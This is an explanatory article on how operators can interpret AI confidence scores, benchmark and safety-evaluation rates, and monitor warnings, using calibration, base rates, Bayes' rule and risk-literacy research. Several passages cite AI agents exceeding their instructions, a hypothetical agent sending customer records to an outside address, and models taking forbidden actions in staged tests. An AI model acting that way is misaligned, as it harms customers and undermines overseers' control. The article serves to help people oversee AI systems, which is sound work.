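# Teaching people to interpret probabilistic and uncertain outputs from AI systems

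## What the numbers from an AI system say, and who has to read them

Many AI systems attach a number to their output, such as a percentage of confidence in an answer, and the people who test these systems publish more numbers about them. Teaching people to interpret these numbers means teaching them what each one measures, how far it may be off and which decisions it can support. Most research on this comes from medicine, where doctors and patients have to interpret test results and treatment risks. Researchers there use the term "risk literacy" for the ability to understand information about risk well enough to make decisions with it. With AI, the person who has to interpret the numbers is the operator, who uses or supervises the system and can accept, reject or stop what it does.

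A hypothetical operator at an insurance company's review desk has to decide what to allow, based on four pieces of information. The company's AI system has read a water damage claim and answered that the policy covers it, "87% confident". On another case, a monitoring program has raised a warning because the AI agent handling the file tried to send customer records to an outside address. The operator also has a benchmark table, in which a newer model scores 83% and the current one 79%, and a one-page safety evaluation of the newer model. Testers ran that model through 500 staged cases, and it took a forbidden action in 3 of them, or 0.6%.

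| Number | Percentage of what | Who produces it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "87% confident" | Answers carrying the same score, of which about 87 in 100 should be right | The AI system, or software around it | Pay the claim or check it first |
| Warning | Two hidden rates: the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and the share of harmless ones it flags | The monitoring program; its developers measure the rates | Block the agent or let it go on |
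| Benchmark score, 83% | Questions in a fixed test set | The model's developer or outside testers | Which model to use |
| Safety evaluation, 0.6% | Staged test cases | The developer or outside evaluators | What the model may do unsupervised |

Programmers already do this kind of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and the company has now made an automatic check the default for most subscribers. The European Union's AI Act also concerns people who operate AI systems. Its duties for high-risk systems include transparency, human oversight and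 accuracy, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, though an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties by 12 to 16 months.

### Rates and their reference classes

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), usually written as a percentage. When cases repeat, it is the share in which the event happens over the long run. A percentage's reference class is the set of cases it is a share of. Anthropic's 97% is a share of all prompts, most of which probably concern safe commands, so readers can't tell from it how many dangerous commands users approved.

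The error rate of the automatic check depends heavily on which actions are counted. The website gu-log (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 17% is a share of known bad actions, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the check fails on 17% of daily traffic.

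Four terms keep such rates apart. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the whole group before any test or warning, is 1%. A monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions, which gives a detection rate of 90% (medicine calls this sensitivity). It also flags 89 of the 990 harmless actions, a false alarm rate of 9%. That makes 98 flags, of which 9 are right, so the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 9 in 98, or about 9%. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, use the same figures for a disease. In general:

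predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

With the monitor's figures, this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0891), again about 9%. The detection rate is the 9 flagged harmful actions as a share of all 10 harmful actions, while the predictive value is the same 9 as a share of all 98 flagged actions. Whole-number counts like these, which preserve the base rate, are called natural frequencies.

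Chance also affects any rate measured from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 of 100 repeated samples. Anthropic's 17% is about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is based on 10,000 actions, and its interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. For the insurance company's 3 forbidden actions in 500, the interval is 0.1% to 1.7%. These intervals account only for chance. If the staged cases were milder than the real claims, the true rate on real claims could be well above 1.7%.

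### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a system's estimate, given as a number or phrase, of how likely its answer is to be right. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often its answers are right. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) write in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* that if a calibrated model gives an event a probability of 0.9, the event should occur in roughly nine of ten similar cases. The insurance operator could test the 87% by collecting past answers with that score and counting how many were right.

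Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Suppose two systems each answer 100 claims and get 70 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help an operator find the 30 wrong answers. System B gives its right answers 99% and its wrong ones 95%. It is badly overconfident, but an operator who knew this pattern could catch every error by checking the answers scored below 97%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that any system like A, with a constant confidence equal to its overall accuracy, has no calibration error.

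Researchers use three measures here. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The error is 0 for System A and about 28 percentage points for System B. They measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 50% for A, no better than a coin toss, and 100% for B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. A has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.27, although only B's confidence scores would help the operator find mistakes.

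Such measures need to be read as carefully as any other number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and concluded that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6, which they ranked as better calibrated, also scored 0.103, so the ranking at the top rests on a difference too small to show in three decimals. A more robust result is that five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks at random among the four options and always reports 25% confidence.

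### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model builds text from small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can turn these probabilities into a confidence score, for example by taking the probability of "B" in a multiple-choice question. *Certainty robustness* (2026) cautions that a high probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training text, which may not be true.

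Developers can correct raw scores by fitting a curve to cases with known answers. The curve maps each raw score to the observed success rate. Cao and colleagues recalibrated a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.06 on 50 test images. They chose the correction method from five candidates by its results on those same 50 images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

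Companies that sell access to a model often don't disclose its output probabilities. Software can instead ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 9 of 10 answers match, the score is 90%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes this method and notes that consistent answers can still be wrong.

The easiest method is to ask the model to write its confidence as a number or a phrase, and an operator who sees "87% confident" in a chat window is probably looking at a score produced this way. Wang and colleagues collected ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a written confidence below 50%, and the scores bunched at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. When they trained one model with a reward for good calibration, its calibration error fell, but its scores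 did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Larger and newer models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found an average confidence of 88%, with 79% of answers correct. The models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on some easy ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models guessed who wrote a text. The Claude models' stated confidence was lower than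 their accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy.

The widest gap between estimates and results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. Selecting problems with high estimates favours those where the estimate was too high, so the gap would probably be narrower on problems that someone else chose. Even so, knowing how often one model is right when it gives 87% on one kind of question is little help in judging an 87% from another. The operator needs a track record for the specific model and kind of claim.

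### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

A probability can fall between 0 and 100% because the world is partly random or because people do not yet know something they could find out. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty. Before a coin toss, the probability of heads is one half because the outcome is random. After the toss, while a hand covers the coin, the probability is still one half for anyone who has not looked, but only because they do not know the result, which they can learn by lifting the hand.

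Tests of AI systems include both uncertainty that no model could remove and uncertainty that comes from missing information. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Based on American life tables, even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. Reasoning models reached 54.2%, so a better model could gain very little. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. ConfidenceBench includes questions that a passer-by could answer but a model can only guess at, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

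What an operator should do next depends on which kind of uncertainty is present. More documents may settle whether a policy covers a burst pipe, but they can't settle whether the pipe will burst again next winter, so the company has to plan for both outcomes. A single confidence score does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that for conversational AI no score can do so cleanly. Researchers define the two kinds in conflicting ways, and in one set of experiments the separate estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The boundary between them also shifts during a conversation, because the uncertainty in a vague question can look irreducible until the system asks the user what they meant.

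### How well people read such numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, here mainly proportions and probabilities. In *Measuring Risk Literacy*, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) built the Berlin Numeracy Test to measure numeracy among educated people, for whom older tests were too easy. Their 300 participants in Berlin, mostly current or former students, averaged 9.7 out of 11 on an older test and 1.6 out of 4 on the new one.

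One of the four questions is about a town of 1,000 people. Half of them sing in a choir, and 100 of these singers are men. Of the other 500 people, 300 are men. How likely is it that a man picked at random sings in the choir? The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. Someone who answers 20% has divided by the 500 singers, which is the wrong reference class. Calculating the monitor's predictive value is the same kind of problem, with flagged actions in place of men and harmful actions in place of singers.

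People who scored higher on the test also did better on a short set of questions about toothpaste claims, cancer screening and weather forecasts. The quarter with the lowest test scores got 66% of these questions right, and the quarter with the highest got 84%. The link held after Cokely and colleagues controlled for scores on a standard intelligence test.

Professional experience seems to add little to risk literacy. In *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students*, Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues (2020) found an average score of 2.33 points among 84 German family doctors with 26 years of practice, and 2.34 among 92 third-year students. The doctors also had to estimate the predictive value of a mammogram from the base rate and the two test rates. The correct answer was 9.2%, but 71.6% of the doctors gave a figure above 80%. Only about one in ten of the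 doctors approached took part, and the researchers suspect that those who did were more confident with numbers than those who didn't.

A good test score doesn't guarantee that someone can work out a predictive value. In *Influence of risk literacy, decision-making styles and motivation on clinical reasoning*, Al-Sayyed, Albert and colleagues (2025) tested 128 medical students, who averaged 2.85 points, but only 25 of them solved at least one of three predictive-value problems. Lakhlifi and colleagues gave one such problem to 681 French-speaking medical students and doctors. About three quarters of those who answered a separate question on the definition of predictive value got it right, but only 15% of the whole group calculated the correct value, which was 26%. Another 38% gave the test's detection rate instead. The median confidence in the answers was 80 out of 100.

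Outside medicine, Dolezel, Shanmugam and Beauvais (2024), in *Assessing Risk Literacy Skills*, found an average score of 1.52 among 184 students at an American university, 13% of whom scored zero. They used a multiple-choice version, on which blind guessing earns about one point, so even this modest average overstates the students' skill. The test is hard enough for the general public that researchers add easier questions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* includes one that asks which is the biggest risk: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

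No comparable scores exist for people who supervise AI systems, and it is unclear whether findings from medical risk communication apply to the numbers they work with. The arithmetic is identical, and the skill does not seem to depend on the subject. When Cokely and colleagues reworded one question for professionals, 56% got it right, compared with 60% for the original, a difference well within chance. The circumstances differ more. Screening programmes give doctors base rates from large populations, whereas Anthropic had 52 real examples of the behaviour its check should catch. AI systems can also report a percentage confidence in their own output, which a mammogram does not include. A doctor can use the same test for years, while an operator may get a new model, with new error rates, within months.

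## How to state a single probability or a range

Whoever reports an AI system's error rate to operators has to choose how to word it, and in experiments people react differently to different wordings of the same result. Suppose staff at the insurance company recheck 1,000 randomly chosen coverage answers that the AI system gave in March and find 40 wrong. Their report could state this as "4%", "40 in 1,000", "1 in 25", "96% correct" or "errors are uncommon".

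A writer can first say what the percentage is a share of, then choose between a number and a word, choose the form of the number, decide whether to add a picture, and finally decide how to show the uncertainty.

### The main body of evidence

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments that showed patients or other lay readers the same health numbers in different ways. The reviewers extracted 1,119 findings about probabilities from 316 papers (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025, *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*).

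The reviewers sorted the findings by the reader's task. Some tasks involve a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect. Others involve comparing two probabilities, such as the chance of a disease with and without a vaccine, or combining several, such as all the benefits and harms of a drug. The insurance operator does all three when reading the 4%, comparing it with a newer model's 3%, and weighing errors against false alarms and costs. Within each task, the reviewers separated outcomes such as remembering a number, calculating with it, judging how large it seems and deciding what to do.

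A format for presenting probabilities can help with one outcome and hurt another. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, give the example of relative differences. If a new model cuts the error rate from 4% to 3%, its developer can truthfully advertise "25% fewer errors". In health studies, relative differences make an effect seem larger than the two original probabilities do, but people calculate more accurately with the original probabilities. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose.

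In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) rated most of the evidence on how well people remember, compare and calculate with single probabilities as weak or insufficient. They counted evidence as strong only if it included at least two credible findings that mostly agreed. Much more is known about how large a probability seems to readers, which the team covers in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025).

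Many designers of health leaflets work from an older set of recommendations, which an international group of experts published in two papers in 2021. One is *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared all 35 recommendations with the new review and found that the evidence contradicted none of them. Several had strong support, including using the same denominator throughout and avoiding "1 in X" statements. Support was weaker for the popular advice to put a number in context and to label it as good or bad.

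The review left out studies of professional audiences and of numbers unrelated to health, so it doesn't cover the people who supervise AI systems or the numbers they read. Research on weather forecasts, climate reports and bus arrivals gives some idea of which findings hold outside medicine.

### Name the reference class

Readers who see only "4% chance of error" can't tell what the 4% is a share of. Some may think 4% of the sentences in every answer are wrong, or that the system fails 4% of the time it is running.

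Bonner and colleagues describe a similar confusion in medicine. A doctor tells a patient that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug develop one, but the patient may expect a problem in 30–50% of her sexual encounters. Bonner and colleagues recommend naming the group and the time period, as in "every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

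People can misinterpret even familiar percentages. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports what pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York thought that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days that follow conditions like today's. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. In the European cities, the most common interpretation was that it would rain for 30% of the day, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area. New Yorkers had lived with such forecasts for longer, but a writer can't assume that readers have similar experience with a new AI system.

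The insurance company's report should therefore say that 4% of the rechecked coverage answers from March were wrong. Stating the unit (answers) matters as much as stating the group (those rechecked from March). If the system gives five answers per claim and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. A reader who thought 4% of claims were affected would underestimate the share of claims with a wrong answer by a factor of more than four.

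### Choose a number over a word

People differ widely in what they take words such as "likely" and "rare" to mean, even though these words seem easier than numbers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964 that he had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

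Defining probability words in advance doesn't stop people from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por tested these phrases in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability that each phrase expressed. Their estimates were too close to 50%, varied greatly from person to person and depended partly on their views about climate change. The estimates became more consistent, and closer to the official definitions, when the researchers printed the numerical range next to the phrase. Budescu and colleagues later found that estimates were also too close to 50% in a study covering 24 countries.

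The European Commission has official terms for the probability of drug side effects. "Common", for example, means a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people think side effects are more likely, or worry more about them, when they read these terms instead of the corresponding numbers. Words also had more influence than numbers on what people planned to do in 8 of 10 findings. Other words may have the opposite effect. One highly credible study that did not use the Commission's terms found that words made a probability seem smaller than numbers did.

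The insurance system's error rate is 4%. Its errors are "common" by the Commission's definition, although the system's developer might sincerely call them "rare". The operator could not learn the rate from either word. The same problem arises when a chatbot expresses its confidence in words.

In 8 of 13 findings, readers preferred numbers, alone or with words, to words alone. An organisation that has to use fixed phrases can follow the climate researchers and print the number beside each one. But the health evidence on combining words and numbers is mixed, and Bonner and colleagues warn that in some newer studies the combination led people to overestimate risks.

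A label can also compare a number with a limit, as in "above the 2% limit for automatic payment". Weak evidence from health studies suggests that labels like "abnormal" help people put a result in the right category. One study also found that they amplified people's reactions, so the company should have a good reason for its limit before it prints such a label.

### Choose the form of the number

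For a single probability, it makes little difference whether a writer uses a percentage or a frequency with a round denominator, such as 4 in 100. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that the two seem equally large to readers. But the 2021 recommendations by Bonner and colleagues cited experiments in which frequencies seemed larger, especially to people with low numeracy. Ancker and colleagues' newer review didn't analyse that group separately, so it could have missed an effect limited to them.

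Very small percentages may be an exception. Bonner and colleagues report some evidence that people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000, though the difficulty may lie in moving the decimal point. "6 in 1,000" is a sensible way to report the result of the safety evaluation in which a model took a forbidden action in 0.6% of staged cases.

The form matters more when readers compare two numbers. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily with frequencies like 40 in 1,000 than with percentages or "1 in X" statements. One large study found percentages in a table more helpful for simply answering questions about a difference, but Benda and colleagues rate that evidence as weak. It is safest to use one form throughout and keep the denominator the same.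 Strong evidence shows that calculating is easier when denominators match, as in 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000, than when they differ, as in 1 in 40 and 1 in 20.

"1 in X" statements also make a probability seem larger. This effect appeared in 16 of 22 findings, at least under some conditions. In two of three findings, the format also had a stronger influence on what people intended to do. Bonner and colleagues describe the bias as small but consistent, and say that people with high numeracy seem as prone to it as anyone else.

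The evidence that "1 in X" statements are hard to compare is mixed, although Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker present it as an established result. Two highly credible studies found that people were worse at picking the larger of two probabilities in this form. Two others found no difference from ordinary frequencies, and in one of these people did better with "1 in X" than with percentages. Still, a larger X means a smaller risk, so an operator in a hurry could easily think that a model that errs 1 time in 40 is worse than one that errs 1 time in 25.

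Decimals rarely help. In one large study of an online cancer risk calculator, people remembered whole numbers best and trusted the estimates most when they had no more than one decimal place. Extra digits also made the risk seem larger. With a sample of 1,000 answers, chance alone could move the insurance company's rate by about a percentage point, so "4.00%" would suggest more precision than the check has.

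Natural frequencies, which help people combine a base rate with error rates, differ from the simple frequencies discussed here. Ancker and colleagues attribute some of the contradictions in earlier research to authors who used "natural frequencies" for both.

### State both the errors and the successes

"96% correct" and "4% wrong" state the same probability, but the choice between them, which psychologists call gain-loss framing, affects how people judge it. For good events, such as a vaccine working, all 11 credible findings showed that people judged the event more probable when told the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. For bad events, four of eight findings showed that people judged the event more probable when told the chance of harm, and the other four showed no effect.

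Framing can also change a choice between a safe and a risky option. In a well-known problem, 600 people are in danger. Option A saves 200 of them for certain, while option B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose A when they read how many people would be saved, but become more willing to choose B when they read how many would die, which under A is 400 for certain. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this effect as moderate.

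Readers are unlikely to ask for a fairer wording, because studies have found no clear preference for either the positive or the negative frame. A developer who publishes "96% accurate" and a critic who publishes "wrong 4% of the time" can therefore each slant the result without readers objecting. The developer can avoid this by printing both counts, 96 right and 4 wrong in every 100.

### Decide on a picture

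The most heavily studied picture is the icon array, a grid of small figures or blocks that each stand for one case. To show the 4% error rate, a designer would draw 100 blocks and colour four of them, so that the reader sees both the errors and the whole group.

Some designers draw only the affected cases, so the reader sees four coloured blocks without the rest of the grid. There is strong evidence that this makes a probability seem larger than either the full grid or the number alone does. It may also make the probability harder to understand. In two studies by one group, people who saw such a row next to a frequency did worse on questions about the probability than people who saw the frequency alone, though Ancker and colleagues rate this evidence as weak.

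A dashboard that shows 40 red marks for March's errors and nothing for the 960 right answers has the same fault, as does a log that lists only an agent's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested operators with such displays, but the health studies give a reason to put the total number of actions at the top of the page.

Replacing the number with a full grid has a slight tendency to make the probability seem smaller, although about half of the relevant findings showed no difference. There is strong evidence that placing the grid beside a frequency doesn't change how large the probability seems. Showing numbers and graphics together also helps people calculate, and the evidence for this is moderate for single probabilities and strong for differences. It is therefore usually best to add the grid and keep the number.

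Design details matter less than one might expect. People remember a probability better when it is shown with human figures than with blocks, but it seems equally large to them either way. Coloured icons should be grouped, because scattering them makes it harder to see which of two probabilities is higher. Elaborate graphics can lead to worse choices. In one credible study, people chose the lowest-risk option more reliably from a plain grid with numbers than from an interactive grid they filled in themselves.

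Stories call for the same caution as pictures. In three of four findings, adding accounts of people who suffered a side effect made the side effect seem more probable. A report that puts a vivid description of one wrongly refused claim next to the 4% will probably make wrongful refusals seem more probable too.

### Show how uncertain the number is

The medical evidence gives little guidance on whether to add a range. Of 12 findings that compared a single figure with some display of uncertainty, five showed that people saw the risk as larger or more worrying when the uncertainty was included, and the other seven showed no difference. One study found that a confidence interval made an estimate less credible only if the interval was wide. In another, people answered questions better from a single percentage than from a range. Bonner and colleagues advise caution because people can find ranges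 unpleasant and hard to understand.

Weather research is more encouraging about stating uncertainty. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, while others also saw how uncertain it was. Those who saw the uncertainty took precautions when they should have, avoided needless ones more often and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt the roads did not improve decisions by itself, but combining it with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results.

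The advantage makes sense because the right decision depends on costs the forecaster may not know. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it saves money on average whenever the probability of the loss is above C ÷ L. Suppose a manual check costs the insurance company €10 and an undetected error costs €200. Checking then saves money on average for any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An operator who sees only "probably correct" can't tell whether an answer's chance of being wrong is above 5%.

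#### Two kinds of range

Writers often confuse the uncertainty of an average with the spread of individual cases. A confidence interval shows only how uncertain the average or rate is. If a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 3% to 5%. A prediction interval shows where new observations are likely to fall and is usually much wider.

Suppose the AI system takes an average of 12 minutes per claim in a sample of 400 claims, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 minutes. The standard error of the average is 4 ÷ √400 = 0.2 minutes, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is 12 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or about 11.6 to 12.4 minutes. The 95% prediction interval for one new claim, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, is roughly 12 ± 1.96 × 4, or 4 to 20 minutes. An operator who mistakes the confidence interval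 for the range of individual claims might promise customers an answer within 13 minutes, but about 40% of claims would take longer.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman studied this mistake in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (2020). Compared with participants who saw prediction intervals, those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it. Confidence intervals also led people to underestimate how much individual outcomes vary.

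People can make the same mistake with error rates. If the true rate is 4%, an operator who checks batches of 100 answers will find between 1 and 8 errors in about 96% of the batches. An operator who has read that the error rate is 3% to 5% may think the system has got worse after finding 7 errors in a batch, but chance alone produces 7 or more in about one batch in ten.

#### Error bars and dot plots

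Error bars are the lines that extend above and below a point or column in a chart. They can show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, so readers can't interpret them unless the chart says which. For the 400 claims, the bars would extend 4 minutes either side of the average if they showed the standard deviation, 0.2 minutes if they showed the standard error, and about 0.4 minutes if they showed the confidence interval.

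Even experts have trouble interpreting confidence intervals. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked published scientists to move two averages on a screen until the difference was just statistically significant. The 473 who responded made serious errors, and many didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. A difference can be significant even when the two 95% confidence intervals overlap, contrary to a common belief. For two independent averages with intervals of equal length, the overlap can be a little more than half the length of one arm (the distance from the average to the end of its interval).

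A dot plot avoids some of this by turning a range into things a reader can count. The designer divides the probability into equal parts, often 20 or 50, and draws a dot for each part at the outcome it represents. For the number of errors in a batch of 100 answers at a true rate of 4%, a plot with 20 dots would look like this:

| Errors in 100 answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
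| Dots | ●● | ●●● | ●●●● | ●●●● | ●●● | ●● | ● | ● |

Each dot stands for a 5% chance. Two of the 20 dots are at 7 or above, so the chance of 7 or more errors is about 10%. The reader doesn't need to know what a standard error is. The plot also shows that 4 errors are far more likely than 8, which a range of 1 to 8 alone does not show.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested such plots in 2018, in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned money for good choices. With 50-dot plots, their expected earnings were 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with no uncertainty information. The plots also led to better decisions than descriptions of the uncertainty in words and numbers. The result may apply to operators better than one from patients who make a single choice, because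 operators, like the participants, make many decisions of the same kind.

### One error rate in five wordings

The insurance company's five possible wordings would probably affect its operators as follows.

| Wording | What a reader may think |
|---|---|
| "4% of the rechecked answers were wrong" | The error rate is small but real. The reader may not stop to ask how many errors that makes in a day. |
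| "40 in 1,000 rechecked answers were wrong" | The rate seems about the same as 4%. It is easy to subtract a newer model's 30 in 1,000. |
| "1 in 25 rechecked answers was wrong" | Errors seem more frequent than with 4%, and an operator may check more answers than the costs justify. |
| "96% of the rechecked answers were correct" | The system seems reliable, and an operator may check too few answers. |
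| "Errors are uncommon" | The rate could be 0.1% or 10%, depending on the reader. Two operators may follow different rules without noticing. |

A version that follows the steps above might read: "In March, staff rechecked 1,000 of the system's coverage answers, chosen at random. Of every 100 answers, 4 were wrong and 96 were right. Because this was a sample, the true number of wrong answers could plausibly be from 3 to 5 in 100. If you check 100 answers, you will probably find between 1 and 8 errors." A grid of 100 blocks, four of them coloured, could go next to it. The text is much longer than "96% accurate", so a crowded screen might show only "4 in 100 wrong, 96 right" and put the rest behind a link.

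## What a warning from an AI system means: base rates and natural frequencies

An error rate summarizes many answers, but an operator has to decide how seriously to take a single warning. Suppose the insurance company's AI agents run 100,000 sessions in a year and commit misconduct in 100 of them, such as sending customer records to an outside address. A classifier, here a program that sorts sessions into suspicious and harmless ones, flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900. Its developer can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The chance that a flagged agent has misbehaved is only about 4%, but an operator who has read the advertised rates may assume it is almost certain.

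### Two ways to get to 4%

This is easier to work out by counting sessions. If 100 of 100,000 sessions involve misconduct, the classifier flags 90 of them, along with 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, or 4.3%, are correct, so a reviewer who opens every flagged session will find about 22 harmless ones for each bad one. Most flags are wrong because harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, which makes 2% of the harmless sessions a much larger number than 90% of the bad ones.

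The other way is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The formula for predictive value given earlier is one form of it. With M for misconduct, F for a flag and a vertical bar for "given", it reads:

P(M | F) = P(M) × P(F | M) ÷ [P(M) × P(F | M) + P(not M) × P(F | not M)]

1. Multiply the base rate by the detection rate: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009.
2. Multiply the share of harmless sessions by the false alarm rate: 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998.
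3. Divide the first product by the sum of both: 0.0009 ÷ 0.02088 = 0.043.

Multiplying 0.0009 and 0.01998 by 100,000 gives the 90 and 1,998 from the count, so the two methods are the same calculation.

Bayes' rule also has a shorter form that uses odds. Before any flag, the odds of misconduct are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45. A flag multiplies the odds by 45, which makes them 45 to 999. The probability of misconduct is then 45 ÷ (45 + 999), which is again 4.3%.

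The flag is informative even though it is usually wrong. A flagged session has a 4.3% chance of involving misconduct, compared with 0.1% for all sessions. Among the 97,912 sessions without a flag, only 10 involve misconduct, about 1 in 9,800.

### How the base rate changes the answer

The same classifier, with the same two error rates, gives very different results depending on how common misconduct is.

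| Sessions with misconduct | Right flags per 100,000 sessions | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

The number of correct flags grows in proportion to the base rate of misconduct, while the number of false flags hardly changes until misconduct becomes very common. With this classifier, half the flags are correct when 1 session in 46 involves misconduct.

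The last row matters to anyone who buys a classifier. Developers often test on equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, because they need enough bad ones to measure the detection rate. On 1,000 of each, this classifier would raise 900 correct flags and 20 false ones. The developer could report that 98% of flags were correct, a figure that machine-learning researchers call precision. At the insurance company, 4% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

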